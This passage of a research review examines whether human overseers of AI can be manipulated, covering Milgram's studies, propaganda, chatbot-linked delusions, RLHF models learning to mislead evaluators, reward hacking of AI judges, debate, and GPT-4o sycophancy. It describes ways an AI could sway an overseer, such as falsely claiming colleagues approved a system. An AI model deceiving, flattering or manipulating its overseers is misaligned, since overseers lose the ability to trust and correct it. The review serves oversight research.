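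The researchers recorded 272 people's decisions and trained a neural network to predict them, which it did with 65 to 79 per cent accuracy, depending on the task. They then used the network to find scores that would push people towards biased decisions, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They could change only the scores, which still had to support the AI's original recommendation.

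Li and Yin tested the altered scores on new people, using two measures of unfairness in each of the four tasks. They found a statistically significant increase in unfairness in three of the eight comparisons. The gap between Black and white defendants in how often people wrongly predicted reoffending was larger among people who saw the altered scores than among those who saw ordinary explanations. Participants rated the altered explanations as no less useful, transparent or trustworthy than the ordinary ones. This suggests that they didn't notice anything wrong, but asking them directly would have been a better test. When Li and Yin used the same method to help people, it made their decisions more accurate in three of the four tasks.

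This experiment is the closest of these to an overseer's work, because people judged cases with help from an AI that someone had tampered with. It also shows why giving a person the final decision isn't enough to make an AI safe. However, the participants were crowd workers paid $1.20 plus a possible $1 bonus, and the cases came from an existing dataset, so nobody's freedom depended on their answers.

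### Advertisements and conversations

Companies already adjust text automatically to influence people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a language model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisements. Meta used RLHF, but replaced annotators' rankings with clicks. The data came from earlier advertisements that differed only in their wording, each of which thousands of Facebook users had either clicked on or ignored.

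In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who used the new model had a click rate 6.7 per cent higher than those who used a model that only imitated good advertisements. For example, if 300 in 10,000 people clicked with the older model, about 320 would click with the new one. Some of the gain may have come from Facebook choosing from more versions rather than from better writing, because advertisers with the new model made 18.5 per cent more versions, and Facebook favours those that perform best.

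The trial shows that a search based on past human responses can produce text that works better on the public. It provides little evidence about how far such a search could go, because the language model was small even for its time and advertisers could edit or reject its suggestions. Also, clicking on an advertisement for a bookshop is not malign, and it is usually not a mistake.

Searches for persuasive conversation have had modest results so far. In their 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations about 707 issues and used it to pick the best of up to 20 replies at each turn. This added only about 2 points to the shift in opinion. Either people are harder to attack through arguments than through images, or choosing among so few fluent replies is too small a search to find anything unusual.

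Other researchers search more widely but don't test people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses a small language model as the listener and explores training persuaders against it by reinforcement learning. The most persuasive existing model gained an average of 1.27 on the paper's measure when it had three rounds to adapt, while no model gained more than 0.23 in a single round. This suggests that back-and-forth makes persuasion more effective, at least when the listener is an AI. But the image experiments show that an AI can be a misleading substitute for a person, since alterations that fool most networks may barely affect people.

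### Reading the results as values of ε

The table treats each experiment as a security test in which some other outcome stands in for malign conduct. Every attack worked on people whose responses the attacker had not used to design it.

| Experiment | What the attacker could change | Result | Comparison | Did people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, two squares | Timing of 25 rewards on each side | 70% of choices on target | 50% | Unknown |
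| Dezfouli and colleagues, rare shapes | Order of 350 shapes | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors | Unknown |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest alteration | Each pixel by up to 2 levels | 52% chose intended picture | 50% | Choices felt arbitrary |
| Gaziv and colleagues, chosen animal | Total pixel change of 30 | 60% named it | 11% | Unknown |
| Li and Yin | Scores in an explanation | Less fair in 3 of 8 comparisons | Ordinary explanations | Ratings did not fall |
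| Jiang and colleagues | Wording of advertisements | 6.7% higher click rate | Model that imitates | Unknown |

The experiments with photographs come closest to giving a value of ε. If naming the wrong animal counted as acting malignly, the 90 per cent result would mean that ε is at least about 0.9 when C is a pixel change of 30. Gaziv and colleagues also tested smaller budgets, so their results give a rough curve of ε against C. Experiments of this kind can only give lower bounds on ε, however many attacks fail, because a better attacker might succeed more often.

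C can also be measured in money instead of pixels. Training one of the resistant networks took about eight days on four graphics processors, and making 100 altered pictures took up to five minutes on one processor. Assuming a price of $2 per processor-hour, the training would cost about $1,500 and each picture less than a cent. The attacker pays for training once and can then attack any number of people cheaply. Data can be cheap too. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents each for the task with rare shapes, so the data from the 770 people used to train that adversary cost about $300.

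Most of the figures describe single choices, but small effects add up over many. An alteration that shifts a choice from 50 to 52 per cent changes the outcome of 2 decisions in every 100. If an overseer makes 100 such decisions and the effects are independent, the attacker has an 87 per cent chance of changing at least one. This matters only when she is otherwise undecided, but an attacker who can choose the moment will wait for such a decision.

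None of these numbers is an estimate of ε for a careful overseer who knows that someone may attack her. The participants were mostly anonymous online workers with little at stake, and nobody had told them what kinds of manipulation to expect. More importantly, none of them acted malignly. They only made mistakes or gave way to small preferences. An investor who trusted a dishonest trustee lost her own money, and even the people who judged Black defendants unfairly were, as far as anyone knows, trying to predict correctly.

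The attackers were also much weaker than the ones the condition has to cover. They worked from general models of the public, and most could change only one narrow thing, such as the order of some shapes. None could learn from years of one person's messages and decisions, or talk freely with her while searching for what would persuade her.

A closer test would give people a duty to someone else, warn them about manipulation, and then search for messages that make them betray that duty. Researchers couldn't ethically try to provoke serious harm, so they would need a milder substitute, such as breaking a promise to another participant for no good reason. Even then, people might break a small promise in an experiment but refuse to do anything worse, or keep it but give in under pressure that no ethics committee would allow.

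## Evidence that messages lead ordinary people to do harm

In the early 1960s, no ethics committee blocked experiments that pressed people to do serious harm. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, paid members of the public $4.50 to help with what he called a study of memory and learning. A man in charge then told them to give a stranger electric shocks. Because Milgram recorded what people did and not only what they thought, his results are more relevant to malign conduct than most research on persuasion.

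### Milgram's obedience experiments

*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes the best-known version of the experiment. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The participant watched the experimenter, also an actor, strap the learner into a chair, then sat in the next room at a machine with 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. Each time the learner answered wrongly, the participant was supposed to give a shock 15 volts stronger than the last. The learner complained about his heart at 150 volts, refused to go on at 300, and fell silent after 345. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter had four standard replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

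The learner received no shocks, but 26 of the 40 participants, or 65 per cent, continued to 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that psychiatrists who read a description of a similar version expected a rate of roughly one person in 800, about 500 times lower than the rate Milgram found. This is a reason to be cautious about any expert's guess, including Christiano's, at how an overseer would behave under pressure.

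Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam and colleagues combined the 21 in which obedience meant going to the highest voltage, and found that 323 of 740 people, or 44 per cent, had done so. The table gives some of the versions.

| What the participant faced | Continued to 450 volts | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read the questions | 37 of 40 | 93% |
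| Two other teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 73% |
| Learner with heart trouble | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner audible in the next room | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| Same heart trouble, different actors | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Same heart trouble, shabby office instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 48% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 38% |
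| Participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter left and told the participant to carry on | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to stop | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 | 3% |

In most of these versions the experimenter made the same request in much the same words, but between 10 and 93 per cent of people complied, so the setting mattered far more than the wording. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since changing only the actors reduced obedience from 65 to 50 per cent.

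The recorded instructions are the nearest equivalent to a message on an overseer's screen. More than a third of the people who received them complied, so an authority doesn't have to be in the room to be obeyed. But the participants had already met the experimenter and agreed to help him, and a stranger who writes to an overseer wouldn't have that advantage.

The highest figure in the table shows a danger of splitting up work. Almost all the participants who only read out the questions kept reading while another teacher gave the shocks, even though they could hear the learner scream. Meta-execution would also split up work, and copies that imitate people may inherit this willingness to do a harmless-looking part of a harmful job.

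Milgram looked for a set-up that would produce a lot of obedience. Russell reports that in one of Milgram's pilot studies, where participants could neither see nor hear the learner, virtually everyone went to the end. Milgram then had the learner kick the wall, because a rate near 100 per cent would have left no room to measure differences. He also relied on what he called *binding factors*, which push people to do things they would rather not. For example, the payment made participants feel obliged, and the voltage rose in small steps, so nobody had to decide all at once to give a stranger 450 volts. Milgram was searching for an effective attack by hand, on a small scale, and he needed only a few pilots.

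If continuing to the end counted as malign, these participants would have an ε of about 0.65 for a C of little more than two actors' wages. Whether it should count depends on whether they were serving the experimenter, who wanted them to continue, or the learner, who they believed was a fellow volunteer and who was demanding to leave. An overseer would be in a similar position if her employer pressed her to approve a system she thought would hurt the public.

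### Partial replications

Researchers can no longer repeat Milgram's full procedure, so *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped at 150 volts, just after the learner first demanded to be let out. This shorter test is a reasonable guide to the full one, because in Milgram's version where the learner mentioned heart trouble, 26 of the 33 people who went past 150 volts continued to the end. Burger found that 70 per cent of people were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent (33 of 40) in that version of Milgram's experiment.

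In another of Burger's conditions, a second teacher, played by an actor, refused to go on and the participant took over. About 63 per cent of participants were still ready to continue, which is not clearly different from the 70 per cent who were ready to continue without seeing a refusal. This weakens the hopeful lesson people often draw from Milgram's rebels, that seeing others refuse helps people to refuse. But Milgram used two rebels and counted only participants who reached 450 volts, so one colleague's refusal might still make a difference at higher voltages.

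Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, also ended their experiment at 150 volts, and left out the learner's final demand for release. Of 40 people who only tested the learner, 36 pressed all ten switches. Of another 40 who had first taught him the material, 31 did. The difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to urge the second group on significantly more often. Responsibility for the learner seems to have made people more reluctant, though most still pressed every switch.

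### Whether participants believed in the shocks

Many participants in Milgram's experiments may have guessed that Yale would not let a volunteer come to serious harm. If so, they did nothing they thought was wrong, and the experiments are poor evidence that words can make people cruel. Milgram replied that 80 per cent of participants later said they fully or probably believed the shocks were real.

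*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of Milgram's experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the reanalysis used 656 questionnaires, and that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

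Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris drew the opposite conclusion from Milgram's data in their Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They write that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have been so distressed. They also found 20 replications of various kinds. In one, participants followed orders to make discouraging remarks to job applicants until the applicants failed a test and lost the chance of work. That harm is much easier to believe in than a fatal shock in a university laboratory.

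All the data on belief come from questions people answered afterwards. Someone who has apparently just given a screaming man a 450-volt shock has a strong motive to decide that he never believed the shocks were real, and experiments on self-knowledge suggest that he might be sincere. The link that Perry and colleagues found between belief and conduct could therefore run in either direction.

Russell argues that the dispute matters less than it seems to, because participants who were merely unsure whether the shocks were real still risked doing harm by continuing. A wall hid the learner, so a sceptic could not be sure. Someone who was 80 per cent certain that the shocks were fake, and continued, accepted a one in five chance of seriously injuring a man. In the version with friends and relatives, one participant stopped even though he said he didn't believe the shocks were real. When the experimenter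 asked why he wouldn't carry on, he answered, "I can't take that chance". An unsure participant is the better comparison for an overseer, who will seldom know that a system is dangerous but may approve it under pressure because it is probably safe.

### Obedience or belief in the cause

Milgram thought his participants had entered an *agentic state*, in which people see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and feel less responsible for the result. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue instead that participants were "engaged followers" who continued because they believed in the science. Participants tended to go along when the experimenter said "The experiment requires that you continue", but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. Afterwards, one participant wrote that he was happy to have been of service.

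Part of this evidence is weak. The experimenter gave the direct order only after milder requests had failed, so only the most resistant people heard it. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the order contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. They also cite a recent experiment in which people were just as obedient when they thought the study was a commercial marketing test. Haslam and Reicher point to the lower obedience in the shabby office, where the science presumably seemed less impressive. But obedience there was 48 per cent, almost the same as the 50 per cent Milgram got at Yale with different actors.

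Recordings of the sessions give further reason for doubt. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 sessions. For each shock, the teacher had to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Obedient participants left out or spoiled at least one step in 48 per cent of these sequences, compared with 31 per cent of the sequences completed by participants who eventually refused. Obedient participants often read the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. People devoted to a memory experiment would presumably have wanted him to hear the questions, although panic may also explain the lapses.

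Grzyb and Dolinski also discuss the idea that people continued because they dreaded confronting the experimenter. In versions where people could stop without confronting him directly, an average of 11 per cent went to the end, compared with 55 per cent where they had to confront him to stop. An overseer who reads messages alone at a desk can refuse without facing anybody, which should help her. But her employer can remove that protection by making her explain every refusal to an impatient manager.

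If Haslam and Reicher are even partly right, someone could persuade an overseer who cares about her employer's mission to do harm by presenting the harm as a service to that mission, for example by arguing that people will die for each week a medical AI is delayed. Strong commitment to the mission would then make her easier to corrupt through such appeals, though harder to corrupt in any other way.

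### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

The effects of propaganda are difficult to measure. People who listen to a station that broadcasts hatred may already have been hateful, so comparing them with non-listeners shows little. Economists have instead looked for cases where accidents of geography let some people receive a station while others could not.

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of more than half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi before and during the killing. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses data on individual villages to estimate how many people took part because of the broadcasts. The method, set out in Yanagizawa's 2009 draft, relies on Rwanda's hills, which can block the signal to one of two villages equally far from a transmitter.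 If people in the village with reception took part in more violence, as measured by later prosecutions, and the villages were otherwise alike, the broadcasts are the likely cause.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the violence, to the station. That is a large effect for a radio station. But if the estimate is right, around 460,000 people would have taken part without it, which suggests that most of the killing had other causes.

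The broadcasts increased militia violence in neighbouring villages as well as in those that could receive them, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Much of the station's influence therefore passed from person to person. The 2009 draft models the radio as a public signal about what people stood to gain from violence. On that account, a listener may join an attack without acquiring any new hatred, because he learns from the broadcast that the authorities want it and knows his neighbours have heard the same thing.

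In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. He compared where people could hear RTLM and when it broadcast its most inflammatory material with the course of the killing, and he interviewed perpetrators. He concluded that the station was not a primary cause and that its broadcasts had an effect only as part of a wider context of violence. The men he interviewed mostly described being recruited face to face.

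Reception also shows only who could have listened. If few villagers owned a radio or chose this station, something else that varied with reception may explain part of the result. For example, a hill that blocks a signal can also slow a militia, so the comparison depends on how well it adjusts for terrain.

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to. An effect of 10 per cent is compatible with Straus's view that radio mattered without being a primary cause, and the large indirect effect fits his evidence about personal recruitment. The case is good evidence that messages can add to mass violence when armed groups and a government are already promoting it, but much weaker evidence that the same messages would have led a listener to kill in peacetime.

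### Radio in Nazi Germany and Croatia

Germany provides a useful comparison because the message on the radio changed while the transmitters stayed in place. Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with better and worse reception between 1929 and 1939. Until early 1933, political news on the radio was slanted against the Nazis, and radio significantly reduced their share of the vote. After the Nazis took control of the stations, this effect disappeared completely within a month.

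Radio owners did not go on voting differently from everyone else after the takeover, which suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered. If the earlier difference had arisen only because owners were richer or more liberal, it should have continued. The Nazis also gained control of the police and the power to frighten opponents at this time, but this alone would not explain the change, because people with poor reception lived under the same government.

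*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) reports that radio propaganda helped the Nazi party recruit members. Once the Nazis had established their rule, it also led ordinary citizens to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. Denouncing a neighbour is an act with terrible consequences, so this is more serious evidence than any shift on an opinion scale.

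But the same propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak. An average over both kinds of place would therefore understate the effect on people already inclined to accept the message.

In Croatia, radio broadcasts increased hostility among people they were not aimed at. Dellavigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, studied Croatian villages near the Serbian border about a decade after the two peoples had fought a war. Serbian public radio makes its programmes for Serbs in Serbia, but many Croats listen when they can get a signal, mostly for the nonpolitical content. Villages with reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more anti-Serb graffiti, so hearing Serbian nationalism had made the listeners more nationalistic themselves.

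Reception in a village depends partly on geography, so the comparison again separates hearing the station from wanting to hear it. DellaVigna and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment, in which exposure to Serbian radio increased anti-Serbian feeling among Croats. The experiment rules out the possibility that the villages just happened to differ, though it measured feelings, while the village data measured votes and vandalism. Graffiti is also much less serious than murder. With the war over and no militia recruiting, the broadcasts made people angrier but did not restart the violence.

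The Croatian case is a real example of the unintentional influence that Dai worries about. An AI might similarly make an overseer hostile to some group by repeatedly showing her what that group's angriest members write, even if the AI's only aim was to keep her informed.

### Delusions after long conversations with chatbots

Unlike a radio broadcast, which gives every listener the same words, a chatbot replies to one person in private and can keep going for months. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and some have called this "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and often involves firmly held false beliefs or hearing voices that nobody else can hear.

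*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital in London after she had gone a week without sleep and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot from the previous three months, an average of more than 20 a day. The chatbot had wrongly told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and a racing heart, and doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness.

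*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose behaviour had become increasingly disturbed over a week. Drugs had set off the episode, but in excerpts from his conversations a chatbot appears to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. Most discussions of the subject lack such direct evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

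In another case, the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a man of 19 who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". Doctors diagnosed psychosis and gave him medication, but after six weeks he had improved only a little. He had become more secretive and now spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. The conversations may have helped keep the delusions going, or he may have turned to the chatbot because he was still ill.

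Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities combine with chatbots' faults of agreeing with users and making things up. For example, if a user suggests that he has a special mission, a chatbot may agree and invent supporting details, which he then cites as evidence in the next conversation. They call this mechanism provisional.

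Case reports can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused it, because they have no comparison group. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for more than a century, and ChatGPT alone was receiving 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Suppose ten million people talk to chatbots for hours a day, and 3 in every 10,000 people develop psychosis each year, whether or not they use chatbots. Then 3,000 of these users would develop it each year by coincidence, and many would leave long records of chatbots agreeing with them.

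To get better evidence, researchers would need to follow heavy chatbot users and similar people who rarely use chatbots, and measure use before anyone falls ill. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of cases and commentaries, notes in one table entry that nobody had systematically measured how intensively the people concerned used chatbots. Without such measurements, researchers can't tell whether the risk rises with use.

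The cases still matter for the (ε, C)-benign condition, because averages can miss rare disasters. An experiment with eight weeks of covert persuasion barely moved the typical user's politics, but it could not have detected a catastrophic effect on one person in 100,000. Someone who believes he has a secret mission may stop caring what the people he serves want, although delusion is not itself malign conduct. An employer could reduce this risk by noticing when an overseer stops sleeping or withdraws from colleagues, since friends and family often see such changes before the person does.

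### How much a single message would lack

A stranger who sends an overseer one message has few of the advantages that the experimenter or the radio stations had. The overseer hasn't agreed to help the stranger, has no crowd around her, and won't hear the message again tomorrow from people she knows. Repetition makes a claim seem only slightly truer in the laboratory, but a daily broadcast, unlike a private message, also shows listeners what their neighbours are hearing. The message may even backfire if the overseer has no prejudice for it to exploit, as Nazi radio did in the less anti-Semitic parts of Germany.

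This makes it unlikely that a short slogan from an unknown sender would turn a careful overseer against the public. The case is different for an AI she works with every day, which can repeat a claim in hundreds of reports and may have learned from her past decisions what she already resents or fears. If it has usually been right, she may give it some of the authority that participants gave Milgram's experimenter. It might also create group pressure by telling her falsely that her colleagues have all approved a system.

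The overseer can counter the last of these by asking her colleagues. Having them present might also help her refuse. Only 4 of Milgram's 40 participants continued after two other teachers refused, compared with 25 of 40 in the ordinary version. An overseer who works alone faces no pressure from a group, but she also never sees anyone else refuse. Her work may also involve small steps like those in Milgram's experiment, because each new model she approves may be only slightly riskier than the last. A limit written in advance would let her compare the latest model with the first instead of with the one before it.

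These experiments are too small to establish the level of security that an overseer might need, even when people are under no pressure. When participants chose the voltage themselves, 1 of 40 went to the maximum. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is 130 times an ε of one in a thousand.

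## Tests of human judges who evaluate AI output

Most overseers read what an AI has written and decide whether it is right, often within a few minutes. Researchers have tested how well people do this, in some cases after training the AI to win human approval.

### Evaluators misled after approval training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after approval training. Some models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and others wrote short programs. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

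After the training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more correct. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong and how often they approved an incorrect output.

| Task and source of approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Incorrect outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
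| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, imitation of evaluators' tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent about as long on each output as before, so they hadn't become careless. Most evaluators made more mistakes after the training: 71 and 76 per cent in the two reading experiments, and nine of the ten programmers.

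The trained reading models were better at choosing or inventing evidence for a wrong answer and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its incorrect programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests but fail others. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

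Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that rewarding approval had caused the models to mislead people.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how often it happens with leading models, which are far more capable. The evaluators also had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words. In the programming task, two simple tests stood in for an evaluator and determined the reward. The evaluators' errors were also honest mistakes rather than malign acts.

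A later experiment found the same problem with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematical problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its work. The stronger model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors.

### More time to check

More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They saw its answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

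Participants answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly without the suggestions and 73 per cent with them. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers would have done as well without any research.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when these were wrong, though less so than when they were right. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". But this is weak evidence if a non-expert would have missed a contradiction anyway. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39 per cent of its research suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. An overseer who knew the subject might have used the 20 minutes much better.

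Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the AI less were right more often. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the AI's when they didn't. This works well when each side knows things the other doesn't, but it provides no oversight of an AI on questions the person can't answer.

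### Debate before a human judge

In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, who relies on each to point out the other's mistakes. Meta-execution instead protects people by hiding most of a message from each of them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If they are right, an AI trained to win debates should tell the truth.

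Debate did not help human judges in the first tests. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, which did not help them choose. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the researchers added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

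Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got better results with longer debates between skilled people, most of them from New York University's debating team. Each question was about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. Debaters could show her short extracts, which the software marked as genuine, and she could ask for more rounds, though this slightly lowered her score. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent of the time with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

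In 46 per cent of judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 per cent of their mistakes after consultancy, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill in arguing should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges did equally well with both methods.

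Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. The study's human judges were 60 per cent accurate without help and 88 per cent accurate after AI debates, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion.

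In both successful experiments, the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, so they could tell her things she had no other way to learn. An overseer deciding whether a training method is safe may have no such text to settle the question. More recent trials have used claims about the real world, about which judges may already hold mistaken beliefs.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while consultancy left it about the same. Debate helped both groups, but its advantage over consultancy was statistically clear only for those with mainstream views.

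In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges had abandoned the right answer by the end of about half of these sessions.

The newest trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Among people who judged alone, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while consultancy had no clear effect.

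| Experiment | Debaters | Accuracy before or without debate | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 60% | 88% | Above 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 41% | 58% | 49% |

The 16-point rise in the last row is less impressive than it looks. Only about 90 people judged those debates alone, so a final accuracy of 58 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The trial shows more clearly that debate can correct people who start out wrong.

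Consultancy is also a weak baseline for finding the truth, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time and a good AI is wrong less often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that gave its best answer. In their own preliminary experiment, people who talked to an AI and read a one-round debate were right 73 per cent of the time, while the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Consultancy is still a fair test of security, because an attacker would also argue for wrong answers.

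Evidence on whether lying is harder is mixed. In the conversations analysed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, persuaders did better when arguing for true answers, but only when initial confidence was high. In one of the experiments, this advantage was statistically significant for human persuaders but not for AI. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they don't show whether an opponent would have exposed the lies.

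Debate may help more during training than these results suggest. When Kenton and colleagues added an AI critic to argue against the model's solutions, the weaker judge stayed accurate throughout training. But the critic could learn to exploit the judge too, unless the researchers constrained both sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a study of four oversight games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods in production.

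### Flattery and what raters reward

Raters can also reward an AI for *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with them even when they are wrong. Suppose three in ten users are wrong about the thing they ask about, and all users give a thumbs-up when the AI agrees with them and a thumbs-down when it doesn't. An honest AI gets seven thumbs-up out of ten, and a flattering one gets ten. Training on these ratings can favour flattery even if every user is sincere, because an answer that confirms a false belief looks accurate to the person who holds it. Wen and colleagues also cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long-winded.

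OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released on 25 April 2025, that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

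Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns, even when the measurements look good.

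OpenAI said in an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how a user feels about a reply at the time, but the harm from acting on bad advice comes later. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The account does show that a few experts' unease can be a better guide than the approval of many users.

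### Help that shows evidence, and help that gives the answer

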